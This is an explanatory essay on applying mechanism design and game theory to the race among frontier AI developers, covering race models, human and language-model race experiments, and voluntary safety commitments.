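# Mechanism design for governing AI development before an intelligence explosion

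## What mechanism design is and why the AI race is a case for it

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory concerned with writing rules. Game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out how self-interested parties will behave under them. A mechanism designer starts with an outcome that would be good for the parties jointly and looks for rules that lead them to it, even though each party pursues its own interest and knows things the designer does not. Economists have used this method to auction radio spectrum and assign pupils to schools. Social choice theory, a closely related field, is the study of rules, especially voting rules, that turn many parties' preferences into one decision.

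Both fields bear on a problem that became urgent in 2026. A handful of frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models, are using AI to build better AI. Many people who do this work want it to go more slowly, but each developer fears slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure keeps any single lab from slowing down on its own.

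### Games and mechanisms

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, including any money, safety and prestige it brings. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player could do better by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. Its outcome need not be good for anyone. An action is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. Players have private information when they know something relevant that others don't, such as how good an unreleased model is or how much a delay would cost.

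A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what each party may do or report and what outcome and payments follow. One example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it wins. Economists call such a mechanism incentive compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting truthfully or by following the rules.

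Two further conditions matter when nobody can force the parties to take part. The participation constraint requires that each party do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. Budget balance requires that payments among the parties add up to zero, so the mechanism needs no outside money.

### Two developers, two games

Suppose developers A and B each choose between racing and taking care, which means slower work and more testing. The table gives A's payoff first.

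| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains 1 by racing whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline.

Suppose an authority fines any developer that races an amount *f*, in the same units as the payoffs. The payoff from racing is then 4 − *f* against a careful rival and 1 − *f* against a racing one. If *f* is above 1, being careful has the higher payoff in both cases, so it is the dominant choice and no developer is fined in equilibrium. This threshold holds only if the authority catches every racer. If it catches only one in four, the expected fine is *f*/4, so *f* has to exceed 4.

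Developers also need a reason to accept the rule that imposes the fine. Suppose the rule binds only those who sign up. If both sign, each gets 3. If A signs and B stays out, A takes care while B races, and they get 0 and 4. If neither signs, both race and get 1 each. These are the payoffs of the original game with "sign" in place of "take care", so staying out is the dominant choice. One solution is a contract that binds each developer only if the other signs too. Another is a government with jurisdiction over both.

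Real developers are also unequal. Suppose A has a lead and expects 3.5 from an open race, while B expects 0.5. A rule that gives each of them 3 raises the total from 4 to 6, but A would reject it because A would get 0.5 less than it expects from the race, which violates its participation constraint. If B also pays A 1, A ends up with 4 and B with 2, so both do better than in the race, and the budget balances. But only A knows what it expects from the race, so it has an incentive to claim a higher number, such as 3.9, to get a larger payment.

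A small change in the payoffs gives a different problem, which game theorists call an assurance game:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here neither developer wants to race against a careful rival. Joint care is a Nash equilibrium, but so is joint racing, because a developer that takes care alone gets 0. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from taking care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing, so A does better by taking care only if *p* is above two thirds. If each developer is only 60% sure that the other will take care, both will race, even though both prefer joint care.

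The obstacle in this second game is a lack of trust. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or hardware, that a party is keeping an agreement. It could remove the obstacle without any fine, because a developer that can see its rival taking care wants to take care as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection without a penalty would not change what either developer does.

So it matters a good deal which game the developers are in, and their public statements can't settle it. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that they expect the company would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game would say this, but so might a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who gains from persuading others to hold back. Favaro and Clark described the incentive to defect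 quietly as enormous, because whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call to slow down was genuine. Because the developers' true payoffs are private information, a prudent designer would want rules that work in either game.

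### What four theorems rule out

In the 1970s, several economists showed that any outcome a mechanism reaches in equilibrium can also be reached by a simpler mechanism, in which each party just reports its private information and honesty is an equilibrium. This is called the revelation principle. For AI, it means that if no rule that gives developers reason to be honest can overcome their secrecy, no cleverer procedure can either. The principle assumes that the designer can commit in advance to how the reports will be used. It doesn't cover a regulator that learns of a dangerous model and then tightens the rules further than it had promised, and developers who foresee this will keep quiet.

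Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem applies to a seller and a buyer who each privately know what a good is worth to them, when trade may or may not be worthwhile. No mechanism can be incentive compatible, meet both participation constraints, balance its budget and still produce trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. If A is selling B a slowdown, some worthwhile slowdowns will therefore not happen unless an outsider puts in money.

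The loss may be tolerable. In the standard example, where each side's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible rule achieves 27/32 of the attainable gains, or about 84%. The impossibility disappears if everyone knows that the slowdown is worth more to B than A could possibly lose from it, because a fixed price between the two amounts then works.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three modest demands. The group must prefer X to Y if everyone in it does, its order of X and Y may depend only on how the members order those two, and no member may be a dictator.

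Majority voting can fail to settle on a policy because each option can lose to another. Suppose the American, British and Chinese governments are choosing between full speed, a pause and pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. In this invented example, the American government ranks full speed first, then pacing, then a pause. The British government ranks pacing first, then a pause, then full speed. The Chinese government ranks a pause first, then full speed, and puts pacing last because it thinks pacing rewards cheats. Majorities of two to one then prefer full speed to pacing, pacing to a pause, and a pause to full speed.

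Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a companion result about lying. If a rule picks one winner from three or more outcomes, and no voter can gain by misreporting its ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship. Suppose the same governments vote between full speed and pacing, and then between the winner and a pause. If they all vote honestly, full speed wins the first round and a pause wins the second, which is the worst result for the American government. If the American government instead votes for pacing in the first round, even though it prefers full speed, pacing wins both rounds.

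Arrow's theorem thus rules out a flawless way of ranking AI policies by vote, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a vote in which nobody can gain by lying. Both theorems assume that voters may rank the options in any order. If every government had a favourite speed and liked other speeds less the further they were from it, the majority cycle would disappear, and a rule that picked the median favourite would give no government a reason to lie.

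### The intelligence explosion and the state of automated AI research

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that capability growth accelerates sharply. The explainer *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The expected cause is automated AI research, meaning AI research and engineering done mainly by AI systems. A better model writes code and runs experiments faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. The end point, which the companies call recursive self-improvement, is a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help.

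How much the loop accelerates depends on the steps that AI does not speed up. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old pace, the whole process would be only ten times faster, an example of Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as the company's model Claude wrote more of the code. If AI also took over the remaining human steps, the supply of computing power and the search for more efficient algorithms would limit the speed.

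By the developers' own figures, AI does a large part of the work and people still direct it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes what such a number means. It objects that too much about the apparent claim is unclear to the public, though its author would radically shorten their forecasts if the gain were real.

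A better indicator is who leads the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own model: it drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how they were done, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the level of automation.

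OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings in different units. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

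People have kept the part of the work that requires judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong track and had its models suggest a better next step. A second model, given the session's outcome, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it rated the AI's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time.

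Giansiracusa told Scientific American that more AI-written code shows that AI is a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". That is a fair objection to counts of code, but it carries less weight against *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study by the AI evaluator METR of the pace of progress itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, but AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

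### Whether to write the rules beforehand

One argument for settling rules early is that power is still spread out. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects on governing explosive growth, warns that an actor who pushes ahead with an intelligence explosion might gain a massive advantage over the rest of the world. Until someone does, each developer and state needs something from the others and has something to offer in return.

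Developers are also more likely to agree to a rule when they don't know who will win. Suppose the winner of a two-developer race gets 4 and the loser gets 0, and each developer thinks it has an even chance of winning. Each then values the race at 2 and would accept a rule worth 3 to it. Once it is clear who will win, that developer values the race at 4 and would reject the rule.

Institutions also take time to build. Favaro and Clark pointed out that the verification regimes for other complex technologies, such as the one for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, took decades to develop infrastructure and trust. Forethought gave the example of technology advancing thirty times faster than now, in which case a century's worth of inventions would arrive in a few years.

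A rule that nobody can enforce may still do some good. When a game has several equilibria, each player's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and a norm proposed in advance can change those expectations. One of Forethought's candidate norms is that no nation may start an intelligence explosion unless another has already begun one or a majority of other nations agrees. Such a norm might be enough to raise confidence above two thirds in an assurance game, but it would achieve little by itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

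The argument for waiting is that too little is known. According to the literature review *Advanced AI governance*, the right intervention depends on how the technology develops, who builds it and which rules are politically viable, and people who disagree about policy often disagree about these facts. Rules based on a wrong forecast could restrain the wrong companies or limit an input that no longer matters. Progress could also stall for lack of chips, electricity or research judgement, in which case burdensome restraint would have achieved little. Anthropic considers such a stall possible but unlikely. Forethought adds that publicity about explosive growth might spur people to try to get there first.

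These are good reasons not to fix detailed limits years ahead, but much weaker reasons not to agree early on who measures progress, who decides, and how the parties revise the limits. Waiting may not bring clearer evidence either. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to automated research were also becoming harder to measure.

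### Why this case is hard

Somebody has to collect the fine in the first game. A government can fine a company on its territory, but no authority stands above the United States and China, and no treaty obliges them to accept the same limits. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must prefer to keep it, given how it expects the others to respond to a breach.

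There are only a few frontier developers, so it is easier to bring them all into negotiations, but an agreement also depends more on each of them. In a market with thousands of firms, a rule can still work if one firm refuses to follow it. If one of a few frontier developers refuses, the others' restraint may only change who is in front. Anthropic makes the same objection to pausing alone.

Developers keep information about their capabilities private, often for a legitimate reason. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The facts a rival would need to check a developer's restraint would often also help the rival catch up. Even evaluators with inside access can disagree with a developer about where its models stand. In its *Review of the "Risks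 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Some outcomes may be impossible to reverse. Fines and lawsuits work because the offender is still there to pay and the victim to collect. A developer that expects a decisive lead has little to fear from a later penalty, and if people lose control of an AI system, there may be no one left to impose it. Rules to prevent such outcomes therefore have to take effect before the harm, based on incomplete evidence.

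The race also has little repetition, which is how rivals without an enforcer usually learn to cooperate. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a probability *d* of another round after each one. Both take care until one of them races, and from then on both race. Continued care gives each an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). A developer that races first gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Continued care is at least as good if *d* is one third or more, a condition that ordinary commercial rivalry easily meets. In a race that one developer may win permanently, *d* falls as the decisive round approaches, and below one third the threat of retaliation no longer deters either developer.

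## Models of the AI race and experiments that test them

The payoffs in the two games above were only illustrations. Formal models of the AI race derive payoffs from assumptions about how much safety measures slow development, how bad it is to lose, and who suffers if an AI system goes wrong. The models reach different conclusions about whether rivals will race, mostly because they differ on a few of these assumptions. Researchers have also begun to run race games with people and language models as players.

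### Skill, shortcuts and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

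A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if disaster strikes, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with *e* = 1 and *m* = 2, where neither knows any team's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning if both choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains *esx*/*m*. It also loses *x*/2, because its lower safety matters only if it wins, which happens half the time. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *m*/(2*e*), which is 1 here, so both teams take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster.

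If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*) in equilibrium, which here is half its capability. A weak team now knows that it can win only by reducing safety, and a strong team has to allow for that. The stronger team still wins. The higher of two random capabilities averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap *g* between them. The weaker team can overtake a leader at safety level *s* by setting its own safety level just below *s* − *g*. It gains from doing so if *s* − *g* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader is therefore secure only up to *s* = *g*/*e*. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can take a fifth of the possible precautions without being overtaken. In a quarter of all draws, the gap is above 1 and the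 leader can take all of them. Averaged over all draws, the risk of disaster is about 42%.

Here, the risk rises from zero when teams know neither capability to 33% when each knows only its own, and to 42% when both know both. Armstrong and colleagues called this effect of more information surprising. A team that knows neither capability prepares for an average rival, but a team that sees a close rival knows it must give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. Learning the rival's capability can also lower the risk, however. With *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, teams that know neither capability again take every precaution. The risk is about 56% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both and the leader takes as many precautions as it can while staying ahead.

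Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous. When *n* teams know nothing, each chooses *s* = *m*/(*ne*), so going from two teams to four in the first example raises the risk from zero to 50%.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that revealing rival states' capabilities makes them compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous the more a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if hostility is moderate or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up.

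A rule that makes developers disclose what their models can do may therefore ease competition when one developer is clearly ahead but intensify it when the race is close. This complicates mechanism design because verification depends on some disclosure.

### The suicide region

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals would not hold back even if the disaster were much worse than losing, because a catastrophe that hits everyone gives nobody a reason to let a rival go first.

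Two players are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. It is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. With probability π it behaves as intended, and the player that deployed it, the leader, gets the whole value. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. In the simplest version the other player, the follower, gets nothing if the AI works and suffers the same catastrophe if it doesn't. The expected payoffs are:

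- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

If *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and π is 0.8, leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/π, or 12.5, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. *D* does not affect this threshold because it appears in both payoffs. The survival threshold, the value of *V* at which the leader breaks even after allowing for the catastrophe, is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, or 37.5.

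Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. At *V* = 25, the leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −20, so a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy will deploy first, even though it expects a loss. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If *D* doubles to 200, the survival threshold rises to 62.5 while the preemption threshold stays at 12.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state survives if it refrains from a first strike against a rival that can retaliate, so more destructive weapons make striking less attractive. But a state that doesn't deploy AI is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

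The incentive to go first is even stronger for a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, deploying first also avoids an extra 10-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe costing 100. With the numbers above, this reduction of 10 in expected cost cancels the whole cost of deployment, and the preemption threshold falls to zero. In this case, a larger *D* makes the developer more eager to deploy. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

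The argument compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. At *V* = 25, joint waiting is worth 0 to each player, which is better than −10. If a coin toss decides who leads when both try to deploy at once, the game is as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −10 |
| **A deploys** | −10, −20 | −15, −15 |

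This is an assurance game, so both players waiting is also an equilibrium, and A does better to wait if it thinks the probability that B will wait is above one third. The race is inevitable only if each player assumes the other will deploy. Tan makes this assumption, arguing that the race is already under way and that acceleration is the default.

That may fairly describe what many developers believe, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs. The size of the catastrophe matters again once waiting is an option. With *D* at 200, A does better to wait if the probability of B waiting is above one seventh. This also weakens Tan's prediction that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, would not slow the race. A disaster that made both players revise *D* upwards would reduce how much each needs to trust the other to wait. The table does make restraint look easier in one respect, because the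 players choose only once. In a real race they would have to keep trusting each other.

Tan proposes changing the players' payoffs rather than their beliefs, by making deployers liable for unsafe deployment and giving the follower a share of the prize.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work. If the AI stays under control, the winner of the race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the states lose control of the AI, both lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1.

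In this model, a winning state has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. Since a pausing state can still win, "pause" here means something closer to slow and careful development than to a halt.

When the states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a state that races beats a pausing rival about 82% of the time. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), pausing against a pausing rival is worth 0.5, while racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That is 0.57 if *C* is 1 and 0.08 if *C* is 5, so a state that considers loss of control five times as bad as victory is good would rather pause, provided its rival does.

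The formulas of Roussel and colleagues can be used to calculate how each state's best choice depends on *C*. If *C* is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do what the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. More uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds, because racing then gives less of an advantage. If the model's measure of uncertainty doubles, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues' point about decisive races also holds in this model.

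An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and that *C* is 3. The frontrunner then pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident. The laggard races, because racing against a careful frontrunner raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". A designer would have to win over the laggard here, whereas in the earlier example of unequal developers the leader needed payment to slow down.

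The paper argues that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is the weakest part of the paper, because polls and institutes show concern but not whether a government thinks losing control is one, two or ten times as bad as victory is good. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely.

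### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or chicken

The players face different games depending on *V* in the preemption model and on *C* in the moratorium model. The table uses the numbers from the examples above, with equally capable rivals.

| Game | Preemption model: value of the AI (*V*) | Moratorium model: cost of losing control (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint is best whatever the rival does | below 12.5 | above 8.9 |
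| Assurance game | 12.5 to 37.5 | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 37.5 to 62.5 | below 1.6 |

Above 62.5 in the preemption model, the two players together expect to gain from deployment, so there is no dilemma. The suicide region coincides with the assurance game. Tan and Roussel et al. therefore differ less in their mathematics than in what they assume the players believe. Tan assumes each player expects the other to deploy, while Roussel et al. assume the players could reach a joint pause through diplomacy.

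A third candidate is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The AI race would fit this game only if one player holding back alone averted most of the danger, and in the models this averts very little. In the moratorium model, the risk of losing control is 15% when both states race and still about 12% when one pauses, because the racer usually wins. Chicken fits better if the danger comes from the two sides clashing, as in a war that neither could start alone.

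The choice of mechanism depends most on the assumption about how bad each side thinks catastrophe is compared with defeat. If defeat seems nearly as bad, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma and a rule needs penalties. If catastrophe seems several times worse, they need to be able to check on each other. The two sides may disagree, and neither can observe the other's estimate.

It is also uncertain whether there are two racers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. This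 fits an assurance game, in which a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race too and so make the belief true.

### A race game with human players

Models can show what follows from a set of payoffs, but people may not behave as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5.

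Choosing Unsafe also earned more points straight away. An Unsafe player earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe player earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and the players split the prize if they were level.

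Choosing Unsafe risked a setback at the end, which could affect only a player who had won or tied and wiped out everything that player had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

The researchers registered two predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players under the 90% maximum were no safer than those under the 60% maximum. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

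The scoring rules may explain why the maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and so to win the whole prize instead of half. That choice carries a setback risk of only about 7% under the 60% maximum and 10% under the 90% maximum.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In their fullest analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter.

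The evidence for the title's claim is thin. The estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe, and it just passes the usual test of statistical significance, but not when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs confirming in a new sample. Since every participant faced a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

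To explain the behaviour, the researchers simulated a population that tends to copy successful strategies. When success strongly influenced copying, the population played almost entirely Unsafe under the 10% and 60% maximums and almost entirely Safe under 90%. The participants' choices did not shift this sharply. The simulation matched them best when success only weakly influenced copying, which suggests that habit and error influenced their choices considerably.

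A more basic limit is that the setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Tan, and Roussel and colleagues all involve a disaster that hits everyone. The experiment shows that people take risks with their own outcomes when a rival does, but it doesn't test whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would restrain them.

### The same race with language models

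*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with AI models playing the companies. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human figure, at 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

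The human players also varied more than the models, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. The two Claude models almost always followed one of two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A simulation that used copies of one model in place of people would therefore miss most of the variety in human behaviour, even if its average were right.

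The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. The share of Unsafe choices changed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious and most risk-seeking descriptions of the company's executive. People's measured risk attitudes had almost no relation to how they played.

It also isn't clear that language models understand the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but they could make sensible-looking choices without understanding the game.

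The study also tried races with three, four and five players. If more competitors make a race more dangerous, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, Unsafe play should rise with each added player. Unsafe play by GPT-5-nano rose from 16% to 27%, then fell to 22%, while for GPT-5.4-nano it stayed between 84% and 87%. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

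### Five mechanisms in words

Neither race experiment tested a mechanism, but *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did, using 1,535 short scenarios in which two parties face a choice about arms control, elections, medicine or some other high-stakes matter. An OpenAI model wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and fitted each to one of six standard games. They include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 assurance games, called stag hunts in the paper. In the main tests, each model played against itself.

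Fifteen AI models chose the action that was best for both parties together in 61% of cases, averaging 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, 57% in assurance games and 77% in chicken. The models differed widely in prisoner's dilemmas, where Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the numbers, the models mostly defected, so some of the cooperation was a response to the story.

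The researchers then added one of five mechanisms to each scenario and ran them on six models:

- The parties exchange messages that bind neither of them.
- They sign a binding contract about what each will do.
- They sign a contract with a penalty for breaking it.
- They agree on payments that depend on what each does.
- A trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each.

All five raised the share of jointly best choices, which was 62% without them. The mediator had the largest effect, at 31 percentage points, and the contract without a penalty had the smallest, at 3. But in games of chicken, crashes in which neither party gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages, because models that expected the other party to swerve often drove straight.

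The result for chicken fits the theory. A rival's promise of restraint gives a developer a reason to show restraint too in an assurance game, but a reason to race ahead in chicken. A unilateral pledge to slow down could therefore help or backfire, depending on which game the developers are in.

The size of the gains is less informative, because the mechanisms were only extra text in the instructions, and no one enforced the contracts or collected the penalties. The mediator may have done so well because a model that simply follows instructions would accept its recommendation without weighing any incentives. The experiment measures how models respond to a description of an institution, but a real institution has to work even when parties look for ways around it.

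### From the laboratory to companies and governments

In an experiment, the designer sets the prize, the risk and the penalty for losing, and tells the players what they are. Developers and governments have to guess at all three, and which game they think they are in depends on their guesses. An experiment that shows how people behave in a prisoner's dilemma can't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are in one.

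Companies and governments are made up of people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president competes with the other party every four years, which may reward decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Within the AI companies, the employees who petitioned for a slowdown want something different from what their employers are doing. A mechanism that satisfies the participation constraint of "the United States" or "Google" may still fail because the people who have to approve it would be worse off under it.

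Experiments are more useful for finding flaws in a proposed rule. If players who know every payoff and can't walk away still get around a rule, there is little reason to expect it to work better in a real race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to their game.

Transparency would be a good thing to vary first, because their players could always see the rival's last move, accumulated risk and progress. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that hiding the rival's progress could make a close race safer. In an assurance game, showing each player the other's Safe moves should help. An experiment could test both ideas by hiding progress from some pairs and moves from others. The results would indicate what a verification system should reveal and what it should keep secret.

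## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

AI companies have so far mostly written their own safety rules. They have promised to test their models, to publish safety frameworks and, in a few cases, to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous. Such a pledge is a mechanism in which each company chooses its own rule, and it changes a company's behaviour only if breaking it would leave the company worse off.

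### Cheap talk and commitment

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer benefits from its rival taking care whether or not it plans to take care itself, so its rival learns nothing from its promise to do so. Promises can be just as uninformative in the assurance game. A developer that plans to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival races, so it also gains from promising care.

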